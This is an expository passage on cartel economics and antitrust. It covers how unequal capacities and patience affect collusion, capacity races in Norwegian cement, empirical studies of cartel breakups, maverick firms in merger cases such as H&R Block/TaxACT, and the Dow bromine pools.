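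Real cartels often leave out some producers. Bos and Harrington cite a study of 54 international cartels, 53 of which were incomplete. The citric acid cartel had about 60% of world production when it formed, and it did not include Chinese producers. In vitamin B1, the cartel's share of world sales fell from 70% to 52% in three years as Chinese supply grew. Bos and Harrington's model holds capacities fixed, so it explains why a small producer might stay out but not what happens when that producer expands.

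*Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* also summarises a model by Vasconcelos (2005), in which all firms belong to the cartel and choose quantities, and a firm with more capital has lower costs. The smallest firm has the strongest incentive to break the agreement, and the largest has the strongest incentive to avoid carrying out a punishment. Moving capital from the largest firm to the smallest therefore makes collusion easier.

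### Experiments and merger decisions

Fonseca and Normann tested the effect of unequal capacities in a laboratory. Each player set the price for one firm in a market with 300 computer-simulated buyers, who would each pay up to 100 for one unit. Total capacity was always 402 units. The table shows how Fonseca and Normann divided it, the threshold for collusion, the average price in the one-shot equilibrium, and the average price players set from the eleventh round on.

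| Capacities | Critical discount factor | Predicted price without collusion | Observed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32 | 65 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 48 | 44 |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66 | 78 |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83 | 73 |

Players with equal capacities kept prices above the level predicted without collusion, while players with unequal capacities set prices below it. Across the four treatments, unequal capacities lowered prices by about 12 points. The difference was large with three firms but small with two, where it was significant only at the 10% level. Each treatment had six markets, with 60 players in all, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

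The number of firms affected prices more than unequal capacity did. Two firms charged about 20 points more than three, although the thresholds suggest that three equal firms should collude more easily than two. A merger that turned three equal firms into two with capacities of 268 and 134 would have raised the price from 65 to 73, but this increase was not statistically significant.

Each market ran for at least 30 rounds, then continued to another round with a probability of five sixths each time. That probability works like a discount factor of 0.83, which is above every threshold in the table, so in theory players could have colluded in all four markets. The results suggest that unequal firms find collusion harder to reach even when it is possible, but the experiment didn't test whether collusion becomes impossible below a particular discount factor.

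Competition authorities seem to agree that equal firms collude more easily. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied the European Commission's merger decisions and found that it rarely expected tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. When it did, the market usually had two firms of roughly equal size. Their evidence shows where the Commission expects collusion, which may differ from where it happens. They also note that explicit cartels often have more members and more unequal ones. One possible reason is that members who meet can agree on unequal quotas, while firms that can't talk have to guess what split the others would accept.

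### Building capacity to win a larger quota

When capacities differ, sharing sales in proportion to capacity gives every firm the same temptation to cheat, so it is the easiest split to enforce under the threat of ordinary competition. Bargaining may produce a different split. If the firms with capacities of 90 and 30 split their gain from colluding equally, the large firm gets about 73 and the small one about 27. The small firm then earns more per unit of capacity than the large one, but the large firm keeps to the agreement only if the discount factor is at least 0.83.

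Proportional shares create another problem because they reward any member that builds more capacity. In the earlier example of two firms with 60 units each, if one expands to 90, its share of sales rises from 50% to 60%. Its profit under competition stays at 40, but its rival's falls from 40 to about 27, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the rival also expands to 90, the split returns to 50–50 and the critical discount factor to 0.5. Each firm now earns only 10 under competition, and both have paid for capacity that doesn't increase their sales.

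Semicollusion is when firms cooperate on price but compete on something else, such as capacity. In a model by Davidson and Deneckere (1990), firms collude on price and choose capacity separately (described in Röller and Steen, *On the Workings of a Cartel*, 2005). The firms may carry excess capacity because it supports collusion, presumably by making a price war more damaging. *Cartels, Profits and Excess Capacity* (Osborne and Pitchik, 1987) covers the same subject. Davidson and Deneckere don't explain why the firms can't agree on capacity too, but they cite real cases in which firms didn't, including German cement in the 1920s and 1930s. German cartels of that period allocated shares by capacity, and their members "raced to increase their sales quotas by building more capacity" (Scherer, 1980, quoted in Röller and Steen). Japanese cartels that used the same rule in the 1950s and 1960s also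 ended up with too much capacity. OPEC's members later had a similar reason to report larger oil reserves and capacity.

Norwegian cement is the best-documented case. Producers built so much capacity during and after the First World War that by the early 1920s it was almost twice domestic demand. After a price war, three of them set up a joint sales office in 1923. A fourth joined in 1928, by which time a merger had reduced the number of firms to three. The office decided how much cement to sell in Norway and gave each firm a quota based on its share of total capacity, but it didn't limit how much capacity the firms could build. They exported at the world price whatever they couldn't sell at home.

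Röller and Steen model the decision to build. Suppose a unit of capacity costs c, and cement sells for P at home and R abroad, with c above R. A firm that adds a unit loses c − R if it exports the cement, but the extra unit also increases its share of home sales, each of which earns P − R more than an export. The firm keeps building until

(1 − s)(Q_D/Q)(P − R) = c − R,

where s is its share of capacity, Q_D is total home sales and Q is total output.

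Suppose two firms sell a total of 100 units at home for 1 each, divided in proportion to their capacity. They can export the rest at 0.4, and each unit of capacity costs 0.5. If each firm builds 50 units and exports nothing, each earns 25. If one builds 50, the other does best by building about 123, which earns it about 30 and leaves the first firm with 12. When both respond to this incentive, each builds 150 units, exports two thirds of its output at a loss, and earns only 15.

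Norway's cement producers couldn't expand freely until the mid-1950s, because they needed government permission to invest while the country rationed imported equipment. Between 1955 and 1968, after the controls ended, their production rose by 150% while Norwegian consumption rose by 50%. In 1968 they exported 828,000 tonnes, almost as much as they had produced in total in 1955. The two largest firms compensated each other for the effects of the rule. The firm with better port facilities exported cement while the other supplied some of its Norwegian customers and paid it for the exports it made in place of those sales. This arrangement covered 54,000 tonnes in 1964 and 73,000 in 1965.

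Röller and Steen consider two other explanations for the growth in capacity. One is that the firms overestimated future demand, but in 1957 one of them forecast Norwegian consumption of 1.35 million tonnes in 1967, and the actual figure was 1.358 million. The other is that the firms built capacity to keep out competitors, but other European producers had the same reason to do so and expanded their exports much later. Using data for 1927–1982, Steen and Sørgard also find in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market* that the pursuit of larger domestic quotas best explains the growth in capacity from 1956 to 1967.

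The claim that the firms exported at a loss is less certain, because Röller and Steen estimate the cost of capacity from the building condition above. That formula always gives a cost above the export price when the home price exceeds the export price, so finding such a cost does not test the model. A comparison with accounting data is more informative. Their estimate has a correlation of 0.96 with the firms' recorded costs for labour, energy and materials, or 0.59 for year-to-year changes. This supports the trend in their estimates more than the level, because the recorded costs leave out the cost of building the plants.

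By their estimates, the sharing rule cost producers 189 million kroner between 1955 and 1968 compared with a monopoly. Norwegian buyers gained 285 million, because the sales office could otherwise only export the extra cement at low prices, so it sold more of it at home. The cartel still kept the home price well above the competitive level. Most of the producers' losses, which grew over time, came from exports.

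The firms had made long-term agreements with each other in 1957 and 1962, the second of which ran until 31 December 1968. Rather than negotiate new terms, they merged in 1968 into a single company, Norcem, which closed the excess capacity during the 1970s.

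## Members with different patience

A member's cost and capacity determine what it gains by cheating and what it loses afterwards, and its patience determines how it weighs the two. The examples so far gave every member the same discount factor, but real firms differ in how much they value future profit. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* gives two reasons. One firm may pay a higher interest rate than its rivals, perhaps because lenders know less about it. Managers may also care more about this year's profit than next year's, because their pay depends on the current share price or because they could lose their jobs if it is low.

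The risk of failure affects a firm's patience more than interest rates do. If a firm survives to the next period with probability q, its discount factor is q/(1 + R) instead of 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. With a 5% interest rate and a 50% chance of survival, the discount factor is about 0.48. Interest rates alone rarely make a firm so impatient, since a discount factor of 0.4 corresponds to a rate of 150% per period.

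### How much each member needs

With equal costs and price competition, a loyal member's share must still be at least 1 − δ, but each member now has its own δ. A division works if these minimum shares add up to no more than the whole market. For n members the condition is

(1 − δ₁) + (1 − δ₂) + … + (1 − δₙ) ≤ 1,

which is the same as requiring an average discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, worked out this condition.

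Suppose two firms have discount factors of 0.4 and 0.7. They need at least 60% and 30% of sales, so collusion works if the less patient firm gets between 60% and 70%. If the second firm's discount factor is 0.55 instead, the firms need 60% and 45%, which add up to 105%, so no division works.

Unequal patience therefore doesn't by itself make collusion harder. Firms with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.7 can collude just as well as two firms at 0.5, provided they can give the less patient firm 70% of sales. If the cartel fixes only the price and buyers split evenly, both firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, so whether the cartel holds depends on the less patient one.

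The rule is more complicated when factories are too small to serve every buyer. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* shows that the average discount factor the cartel needs then rises with the price, so some groups can collude at a moderate price but not at the monopoly price.

Unequal costs can also change which agreement survives. Suppose again that two firms face demand of 20 − p and have unit costs of 1 and 3. They can choose either of Hattori's two schemes, a payment to the high-cost firm for staying out or a common price with evenly split sales. They would negotiate a payment of about 28 a period, and the low-cost firm would then need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep to the agreement, while the high-cost firm would need at least 0.61. Under the common price, the low-cost firm needs at least 0.8, because it gives up half the market, and the high-cost firm needs at least 0.5.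 If the low-cost firm's discount factor is 0.85 and the high-cost firm's is 0.55, only the common price holds. Hattori thinks efficient firms tend to be more patient, which would help explain why some cartels don't use the more profitable scheme. The two firms could also make the payment scheme hold by raising the payment to just over 32.

### Whether impatience pays

The loyalty conditions usually leave a range of possible shares, and theorists disagree about where in that range the firms will settle. Harrington used the Nash bargaining solution. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson 2006) reports that this gives two firms equal shares whenever both discount factors are above 0.5. A constant profit of π is worth π/(1 − δ) to a firm with discount factor δ, so patience scales the firm's gain without changing which split the rule selects. Patience matters only when an even split would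 drive the impatient firm to cheat. With discount factors of 0.4 and 0.7, the rule selects a 60–40 split in the impatient firm's favor, the closest to even that keeps both firms loyal.

Andersson found this symmetry surprising and modelled the negotiation directly. Two firms take turns to propose a division, and they earn nothing until one accepts. Delay costs the impatient firm more, so it will accept less. But the patient firm has to offer it enough to keep it loyal once the cartel starts. If the patient firm A proposes first, the impatient firm B gets the larger of

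δ_B(1 − δ_A)/(1 − δ_Aδ_B) and 1 − δ_B.

The table shows the result when A's discount factor is 0.9.

| B's discount factor | Share B needs to stay loyal | Share B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 47% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.76 | 24% | 24% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 60% |

If B is slightly impatient, it loses nearly half its share because A can exploit B's hurry to settle. Once B's patience falls below about 0.76, further impatience increases its quota. B does somewhat better if it makes the first proposal, but the pattern is similar.

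This model can't explain why real cartels quarrel over quotas for so long, because both firms know each other's discount factors and agree at once. In practice, members have to guess how patient the others are. A firm that wants a larger quota has a reason to claim that it is desperate for cash, and the others may find the claim hard to check.

### Taking profits early

Firms that differ in patience can also gain by trading over time, with the impatient one taking more now and the patient one more later. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) analysed such trades in two-player repeated games and showed that the players can reach combinations of payoffs that equally patient players could not reach, however they divided each period's profit.

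Suppose a cartel earns 100 per period and has two members, A with a discount factor of 0.7 and B with 0.4. Under a constant division, B gets 60 per period and A gets 40. If B instead takes the whole 100 in the first period and A takes everything from then on, the plan is worth the same to B as a steady 60, and it is worth as much to A as a steady 70, well above the original 40.

But B would break this bargain, because from the second period it earns nothing by staying loyal and could take 100 by undercutting A. To prevent this, A must always leave B a future worth at least a steady 60, which rules out most of the trade. A smaller trade still works, in which B takes about 93 in the first period and 60 in every later period. This plan is worth a steady 80 to B and a steady 30 to A. Under a constant 70–30 division, A would also get 30 but B would get only 70.

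Lehrer and Pauzner found that many such plans fail however patient the players are, even though both players would do better under the plan than on their own. A plan can attract the impatient player at first because that player's good years come first. Once those years are over, the rest of the plan may be worth less to that player than leaving, and the patient player can't take back what it has already given.

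*Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, by Obara and Zincenko, finds that when more than two firms collude efficiently, the most patient and the least patient tend to dominate the market in the long run. The minimum shares may explain this. Suppose three firms have discount factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The least patient always needs at least 60% of the market, and the middle one needs at least 10%. If both have taken their extra profits early and fallen back to these minimums, the most patient firm gets the remaining 30%.

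Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, describes a similar path, in which impatient firms start with the largest share and gradually give it up to patient ones. Liu also finds that collusion is easier to sustain if one firm sets its price first and the others follow. This is probably because the followers can respond to a price cut by the leader in the same period.

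### Trading over time in the laboratory

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people make these trades. They paired 204 participants at Princeton for a repeated game. In each round, the players could coordinate on one of two outcomes, one paying 6 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other paying the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. After each round, each player's game continued with a fixed probability, which served as a discount factor. The players could chat before each game.

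When one player had a continuation probability of 30% and the other 90%, the pair traded over time in 93% of games. The impatient player received the payoff of 6 for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player received it from then on. Switching after two rounds maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs when each player's stream is converted to a steady amount. When both players had a continuation probability of 90%, they nearly always took turns instead.

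Players also agreed more easily when their patience differed. When both had 30%, each badly wanted the first round, and 10% of conversations ended without a plan. When one had 30% and the other 40%, fewer than 1% ended without a plan, and the less patient player usually went first.

These results show that people can find the trade, but they don't test whether an impatient cartel member would keep to it. In this game, a player who refuses to accept the 1 while the partner plays for the 6 gets nothing that round, so cheating never brings an immediate gain, whereas a cartel member who undercuts the others takes their sales. The impatient player also had little at stake in later rounds. Its fourth round had only about a 3% chance of counting, although the players continued for at least 12 rounds without knowing whose game had ended.

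### When a member runs short of money

A member's patience can change after the cartel has set its quotas. Suppose two firms with discount factors of 0.9 split the market evenly, and then one gets into financial trouble. If its discount factor falls to 0.45, it needs 55% of sales, so giving it five more points of market share saves the cartel. If its discount factor falls to 0.05, it needs 95% while the healthy firm still needs 10%, and no division works. Even when a new division would work, the healthy firm may not want to rescue the weaker one. A model by Fershtman and Pakes (2000) includes cases where stronger firms prefer a price war, because a firm that is likely to close is a poor partner and low prices drive it out sooner.

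*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) looks for this effect in 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average and provided 654 cartel-years of data. The sample excludes state-run cartels such as OPEC. The paper estimates how different conditions affect the risk that a cartel still operating at the start of a year ends during it. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a condition doubles this risk, and 0.5 means that it halves it.

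Authorities ended 49 of the cartels although no member had asked for leniency. Levenstein and Suslow analysed the other 32 separately, and most of these ended because of cheating, growth by outsiders or a member confessing in return for leniency. They counted confessions as the cartel's own failure, because a firm that confesses has decided that staying in is no longer worth it. Shell, for example, applied for leniency in the European wax cartel a few weeks after the cartel's members failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg.

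The study measured patience by whether the financially weakest member earned enough to cover its interest payments. When it didn't, the hazard ratio for cartel breakup was 3.4. The rate on three-month US Treasury bills, which affects all firms, had a hazard ratio of 0.96, indistinguishable from no effect. This fits the idea that the least patient member breaks the cartel.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The data cover 73 cartels, and a member failed to cover its interest in only about 4% of observations. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 10. Causation could also run the other way, since a cartel that is already breaking down earns its members less.

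### Compensation and punishment

About a third of the cartels had a compensation scheme like the citric acid makers', in which a member that oversold made up the difference to the others. The hazard ratio for having one was 0.14, or about an 86% lower risk. These schemes may suit impatient members because they limit the gain from overselling without relying on losses far in the future. But members who trust each other are more likely to set one up, and Levenstein and Suslow think the estimate partly reflects that trust.

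Cartels that punished members had a hazard ratio of 4.1. This is compatible with the theory that the threat of punishment holds cartels together. Nearly all the cartels could threaten retaliation, but only 19% carried it out. When a threat works, no punishment follows, so the cartels that punished were mostly those already in trouble.

The data coding adds to this problem because it counts a cartel that punished at any point as a punishing cartel for its whole life, even if the price war came just before the end. Some punishments also arose from disputes over the cartel's terms. When Løgstør, a maker of insulated pipes, refused the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB, prices fell by 20% in major markets, though the cartel survived. The estimate is therefore weak evidence on whether a cartel in trouble would last longer if it didn't punish.

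### A larger sample with a different result

Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, repeated the test on 247 price-fixing cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013 and found nearly the opposite. Cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, while the measures of financial weakness had no significant effect.

Those measures were much cruder than the earlier study's. Most of the firms were privately held, so Levenstein and Suslow used the finances of publicly traded companies in the same industry, which may be a poor guide to the weakest member of a particular cartel. The longer period included larger swings in interest rates, which makes the effect of rates easier to detect. Prosecutors determined many of the end dates, and the data don't record why each cartel ended. Both studies support the view that impatience breaks up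 cartels, but only the earlier one had data on the finances of individual members. The evidence that one unusually impatient member is enough to break up a cartel therefore comes mainly from that study's few cases.

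## Maverick firms in merger cases

Even without a cartel, firms can raise prices through tacit collusion, but only as far as every important seller is willing to follow. Competition authorities call a firm a maverick if its incentives make it unusually unwilling to go along with higher prices. If a rival buys the maverick, the remaining firms may be able to charge more.

American courts had long presumed that a merger harms competition if it greatly increases concentration, the extent to which a few firms dominate a market. By the end of the 1990s that presumption was weakening, partly because economists disagreed about the reasons for it. In *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, the law professor Jonathan Baker (2002) proposed basing the analysis on the maverick, the firm that keeps coordination from working fully. An authority would identify that firm, then ask how the merger would change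 its incentives.

### The firm that limits the price

Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price p, and three firms with unit costs of 20, 30 and 40 each make a third of the sales. Each firm matches any price cut at once, so nobody wins customers by undercutting, and the price settles at the lowest price any of them prefers. Their preferred prices are 60, 65 and 70, so the price is 60. At 65, the lowest-cost firm would earn 525 instead of 533, while the highest-cost firm would earn 292 instead of 267.

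If the firms with costs of 30 and 40 merge and keep both factories running as before, the merged firm would prefer a price of 67.5, but the low-cost firm still holds the price at 60. If the firms with costs of 20 and 40 merge instead, their average cost is 30. The merged firm and the remaining firm then both prefer a price of 65, so the price rises to 65. Market shares change in the same way in both mergers, so an authority that looked only at shares would treat them alike.

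Low cost is only one reason a firm may hold down the price a group can agree on. If a firm has spare capacity or cares little about future profit, the group may have to keep the price low enough that the firm won't cheat. *Comments on Applying the Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (Baker, 2004) therefore counts as a maverick any firm that limits coordination, whether or not it is visibly disruptive. Even a very small firm can be a maverick. Liggett, which may have been the maverick in the cigarette industry in the 1980s and 1990s, had only 2% to 5% of national sales.

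A merger can also restrain a maverick that isn't part of it. The Justice Department allowed the door maker Premdor to buy Masonite only under a settlement. As Baker reads the case, the department thought that one of the two companies was the maverick in doorskins, the panels that form the faces of a door, and that the other was the main supplier to independent firms that were mavericks in finished doors. In the department's alternative theory, the maverick was a large competitor outside the merger that would have become more cautious because the merged company could punish it more severely.

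### How to find one

Baker suggests identifying a maverick by its past conduct, such as a pattern of refusing to follow when rivals raise prices. This works only if the firms were plausibly coordinating. A price cut alone is weak evidence that a firm is a maverick, because the firm may expect the real maverick to cut and may reverse its own cut if that doesn't happen.

A natural experiment in which only one firm's costs change is more informative. The market price should move only if that firm is the maverick. In the three-firm example, raising the low-cost firm's cost from 20 to 26 moves the price from 60 to 63, while raising the highest-cost firm's cost from 40 to 46 leaves it at 60.

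An investigator can also look for features that would give a firm reason to resist, especially a small stake in the market relative to its ability to expand. A firm with 5% of sales and room to double its output loses little on existing customers when it cuts its price. This is probably the weakest of the three methods. Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020) point out in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior* that every industry has a firm with the lowest costs, but many have no recognised maverick.

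Baker says investigators should fall back on market concentration when they can't identify the maverick or can't tell how the merger would affect it.

### The American guidelines

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish guidelines on how they assess mergers. Courts don't have to follow them but often cite them. The 1992 version described mavericks as firms with a greater incentive than most of their rivals to depart from coordinated prices. The 2010 version gave examples, such as a firm that tends to lead price cuts, and said that a merger that eliminates a maverick from a market vulnerable to coordination is likely to cause harm.

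The 2023 guidelines, which replaced the 2010 ones, go further. The agencies now presume that a market is vulnerable to coordination after a merger if the merger eliminates a maverick, if the market is highly concentrated, or if firms have tried to coordinate before. The guidelines also cover mergers that leave the maverick in business but change its incentives. Hovenkamp (2026) calls them a step back from the 2010 guidelines, which declared preventing market power to be their unifying theme. The 2023 guidelines were still in use in autumn 2026, when Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) cited them in its review of the third quarter.

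Nearly 20% of the mergers that the FTC challenged between 1993 and 2003 over concerns about coordination involved an alleged maverick, according to a count by Coate (2006) that Kwoka and colleagues cite. The maverick claim was usually a supporting argument. According to *Are we there yet* (2025), an article published by a consultancy, judges tend to doubt claims about future coordination unless the firms coordinated before the merger, and to discount old evidence that they did. This is a problem for the theory, because an effective maverick may be the reason the firms did not coordinate earlier.

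### H&R Block and TaxACT

In October 2010 H&R Block, a chain of tax-preparation offices that also sold software, agreed to pay $287.5 million for the company that made TaxACT. Both companies' software helped people prepare their own tax returns on a computer. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had about 62% of this market, H&R Block about 16% and TaxACT about 13%. In May 2011 the Justice Department sued to stop the deal.

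Much of the department's evidence concerned free products. Several software companies had agreed with the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), to provide free filing, mainly for people on lower incomes. TaxACT used this arrangement to offer free federal returns to everyone. Intuit proposed that the companies limit their free offers, and TaxACT objected. Intuit, H&R Block and others then lobbied the IRS, which imposed limits. TaxACT responded by offering free federal returns to everyone on its own website, and its larger rivals later introduced free products too. The department also relied on internal H&R Block documents that discussed buying TaxACT as a way to regain control of prices.

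The companies denied that TaxACT was a maverick, or at least that it still was one. They argued that together they would compete more strongly with Intuit. They also argued that Intuit had reasons to keep a good free product, since free users often buy something later, and that small sellers such as TaxHawk and TaxSlayer could expand if prices rose.

The court barred the acquisition on 31 October 2011. In her November opinion, Judge Howell (2011), in *U.S. v. H & R Block, Inc*, found the argument over the word "maverick" unhelpful, including TaxACT's use of the word for itself in a press release. She asked instead whether TaxACT consistently helped hold prices down, and concluded that it did. It had started the free offer to all taxpayers, and it was still the only sizeable seller whose business depended mainly on a good free product with low-priced extras. She thought the smaller sellers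 were unlikely to replace it. The companies abandoned the deal within days.

The evidence fits Baker's test of past conduct unusually well, because TaxACT resisted in the dispute over free filing while its rivals cooperated. But the merger would also have reduced the number of significant sellers from three to two in an already concentrated market, which was enough to create a presumption against it. The case therefore doesn't show that a maverick argument would succeed without high concentration.

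### Mobile networks

The Justice Department also used the argument in 2011 against AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile, a smaller American mobile network, and AT&T dropped the deal that December. The economist Eric Fruits, in Truth on the Market's *There's always a reason to block a merger* (2019), denies that T-Mobile was a maverick. It introduced 4G later than its rivals, so he thinks it was selling an inferior product at a lower price. He also says he has seen no evidence that it constrained AT&T's prices. The second point matters more, because an inferior product can still hold down a rival's price if enough customers would switch to it.

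The European Commission faced a clearer case in 2006, when T-Mobile's Austrian subsidiary wanted to buy tele.ring, a small network with low prices. Data on customers who kept their phone numbers when they switched networks showed that more than half had moved to tele.ring. Larger networks had less reason to cut prices, because lower prices would have reduced revenue from their many existing customers. The Commission expected the purchase to raise prices even if the remaining networks did not coordinate, so it applied the idea of a maverick without the theory of collusion behind it. It allowed the purchase after T-Mobile agreed to transfer radio frequencies and mast sites to smaller competitors.

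Merger cases involving mavericks are rare in Europe. Bromfield and Olczak (2018), cited by Kwoka and colleagues, reviewed 274 merger investigations since 2000 and found references to mavericks in 22. The Commission pursued the maverick argument successfully in five.

### A type of firm, or a firm in a certain position

Some people like to beat their rivals, and Engel and Ockenfels's *Maverick* tests whether this could explain mavericks. Participants first divided money between themselves and another person, which measured how much they cared about the other's payoff (their social value orientation). A rivalistic person might, for example, prefer 8 for themselves and 2 for the other person to 9 each. The participants then set prices in a laboratory market with a few sellers. The rivalistic participants bid more aggressively, which disciplined the incumbent sellers. Engel and Ockenfels conclude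 that such attitudes may justify protecting mavericks.

This shows that a taste for competing can be enough, at least among individuals. But a company's managers answer to owners who want profit, and a new owner can replace them. The finding also does little to help a competition authority spot a maverick, because the authority can't give managers the same test.

Players in an experiment may also set low prices because they misunderstand the game. Truth on the Market's *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020) makes this criticism of an experiment by Darai, Roux and Schneider in which players who set low prices were reluctant to merge. It suggests that these players may not have understood that merging and charging the maximum price was most profitable. About 80% of the markets still ended as monopolies, so most of the supposed mavericks eventually sold their firms.

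In *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, Loertscher and Marx instead define a maverick relative to a particular group of suppliers. The suppliers could agree that only one of them will bid for each contract, but every member has to win often enough to do better than it would by competing. A maverick is a firm whose presence in the group makes this impossible, although the others could manage it without that firm. The same firm could be a maverick in one group and a willing member of another.

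Kwoka and colleagues treat maverick behaviour as a choice that changes as a firm grows. In their numerical example, rescaled here, buyers take 100 − p units at price p, an incumbent has a unit cost of 20, and a newcomer produces at no cost but has limited capacity. If the newcomer can make 10 units and acts alone, it sells them all, the incumbent sets a price of 55 for the remaining buyers, and the newcomer earns 550. If the two cooperated, the price would be 60, but they would divide their combined profits in proportion to output, and the newcomer would get only 450. At a capacity of 25, the newcomer would earn about 1,188 alone and about 1,313 by cooperating. It switches to cooperating at a capacity of 20, and the price jumps from 50 to 60.

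The result depends heavily on the pooling rule. The newcomer sells its full capacity of 10 units at a price of 60, which brings in 600, and the rule requires it to pay 150 of that to the incumbent. A payment of 40 instead would make both firms better off than acting separately. The newcomer is a maverick in this model only because the firms can't agree on a different division.

Southwest Airlines, whose low fares forced down those of older American carriers, offers some support for the idea that mavericks change. Its cost per seat-mile was almost 30% below the older carriers' average in 2002 but only 7% below it in 2014, and it cut nearly 10% of its domestic departures between 2007 and 2012. Kwoka and colleagues report that in 2009–2010 older carriers' fares were 21% lower on routes where Southwest had less than a quarter of the traffic, about 30% lower where it had between a quarter and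 a half, and 21% lower where it had more than three quarters. The fares are better evidence than the departures, because a recession and high fuel prices led other airlines to cut flights in those years too.

### Whether a merger can create a maverick

In the three-firm example, if the firms with costs of 30 and 40 merged and this lowered their cost to 10, they would prefer a price of 55, and the market price would fall from 60 to 55. The American guidelines in force in 2020 accepted that cost savings could work this way by "creating a new maverick firm". Heinz and Beech-Nut made a similar argument about baby food, claiming that together they could challenge the market leader, Gerber, but an appeals court stopped their merger in 2001.

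The Justice Department tried to create a maverick when it approved T-Mobile's merger with Sprint. It required the companies to sell assets to Dish, a satellite television company, and expected Dish to become a disruptive fourth network. Kwoka and colleagues note that the department never explained how another company would take on a maverick's role. In 2025 Dish's parent, EchoStar, agreed to sell large blocks of radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and to rely on AT&T's network to serve its mobile customers.

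## When one member's costs fall

A cartel member can become a maverick without any merger if it finds a cheaper way to make its goods. Competing may then be worth more to it than the terms that suited it before, which can give it good reason to leave even if every member has kept the agreement.

### The old terms stop paying

In the 20-and-40 market, two firms with a discount factor of 0.8 could sustain only one division under grim trigger, with a price of 60 and 80% of sales for firm 1. Suppose a new process then cuts firm 1's cost from 20 to 10. Under the agreement, firm 1 sells 32 units and earns 50 on each, so its profit rises from 1,280 to 1,600. If it competes, it charges just under 40, sells 60 units and earns 30 on each, so its profit rises from 1,200 to 1,800. Firm 1 saves 10 per unit on 60 units if it competes but on only 32 under the agreement, so competing is now more profitable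 and it leaves.

A new agreement has to earn firm 1 at least 1,800. Its preferred price is now 55, at which the whole market would be worth 2,025 to it, so it needs at least 89% of sales. Under grim trigger, the two firms stay loyal if

s ≥ 1 − δ/9 and s ≤ δ,

where s is firm 1's share. Both conditions can hold only if δ ≥ 0.9. At exactly 0.9 the split is 90–10, and firm 2 earns about 68 instead of 160. More patient firms could leave firm 2 slightly more, but always less than 75 at a price of 55 and never more than about 81 at any price. If the discount factor is still 0.8, no agreement can hold.

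The cartel can also add less to what firm 1 would earn by competing, at most 225 instead of 400. If firm 1's cost fell to zero, the cartel could add only 100, and the critical discount factor would be 0.96.

An innovator whose costs fall far enough below its rival's doesn't need a cartel. If firm 2's cost were 55, firm 1 could charge its monopoly price of 55 and firm 2 couldn't profitably undercut it. Economists call an innovation drastic when it lowers the innovator's monopoly price to its rival's cost or below. With firm 2's cost at 40, no innovation could be drastic, because firm 1's monopoly price would be 50 even if its costs fell to zero.

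A discovery by the weaker member has the opposite effect. If firm 2's cost falls from 40 to 30, firm 1's profit from competing drops from 1,200 to 700, and the critical discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The old 80–20 split still holds, but firm 2 may ask for more.

### Proving that costs have fallen

Firm 1 can hide a small fall in its cost. While its cost stays above about 17, it earns more under the old terms than it would by competing, so if it is patient enough it can stay in the cartel and keep the extra profit. After a larger fall, it has a reason to tell firm 2 and ask for a bigger share. But firm 2 may not believe it, because a firm with a cost of 20 would also want 90% of sales.

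A firm can prove the claim by selling for a while at a price that a high-cost firm couldn't afford. At a price of 15, firm 1 earns 425 a period if its cost is 10 and loses 425 if its cost is 20. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, suggests that some price wars work like this. Once the others believe the low-cost firm, they cut their own output and give it a larger share. But a firm can also start a price war just to force better terms, even if its costs haven't changed. Historians can't tell the two kinds of war apart unless they can see the change in technology.

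### Dow and the bromine pools

Levenstein tested these ideas on the bromine industry between 1885 and 1914, using signed agreements and company letters. Americans used bromine mainly to make potassium bromide, a sedative. About a dozen small firms, most of them near the Ohio River, produced bromine as a by-product of salt. They sold it through a pool to two drug manufacturers, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman, which made it into potassium bromide and distributed the drug nationally. A German cartel controlled the European market, and for most of the period the two sides agreed to stay out of each other's territory.

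In the early 1890s a chemist, Herbert Dow, began making bromine in Midland, Michigan, by a new process that used electricity instead of heat. It turned brine into finished bromides in one continuous operation, while the Ohio River firms shipped liquid bromine for someone else to convert. Once perfected, the process gave a purer product at a lower cost. But an efficient plant had to be at least ten times the size of an Ohio River firm's, so Dow needed much larger sales.

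The new process didn't break the pool at first. From 1894, Dow's company sold its whole output to the pool's two distributors under contracts that limited its production. The limit rose from 150,000 to 200,000 pounds a year by 1896, but the company could have made more than 350,000. When the contract came up for renewal, the company considered fighting. The distributors threatened to release a stockpile that Dow's side believed to be about 800,000 pounds. The company's treasurer warned that it would come out of a fight with "feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken". In 1897 the company signed for another five years at 200,000 pounds a year.

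A credible threat therefore kept Dow, a low-cost producer, on a small quota for eight years. The arrangement may also have suited Dow for a time. *Mass Production Conquers the Pool* (Levenstein 1995) describes mass producers such as Dow joining collusive distribution arrangements while they were still improving their processes.

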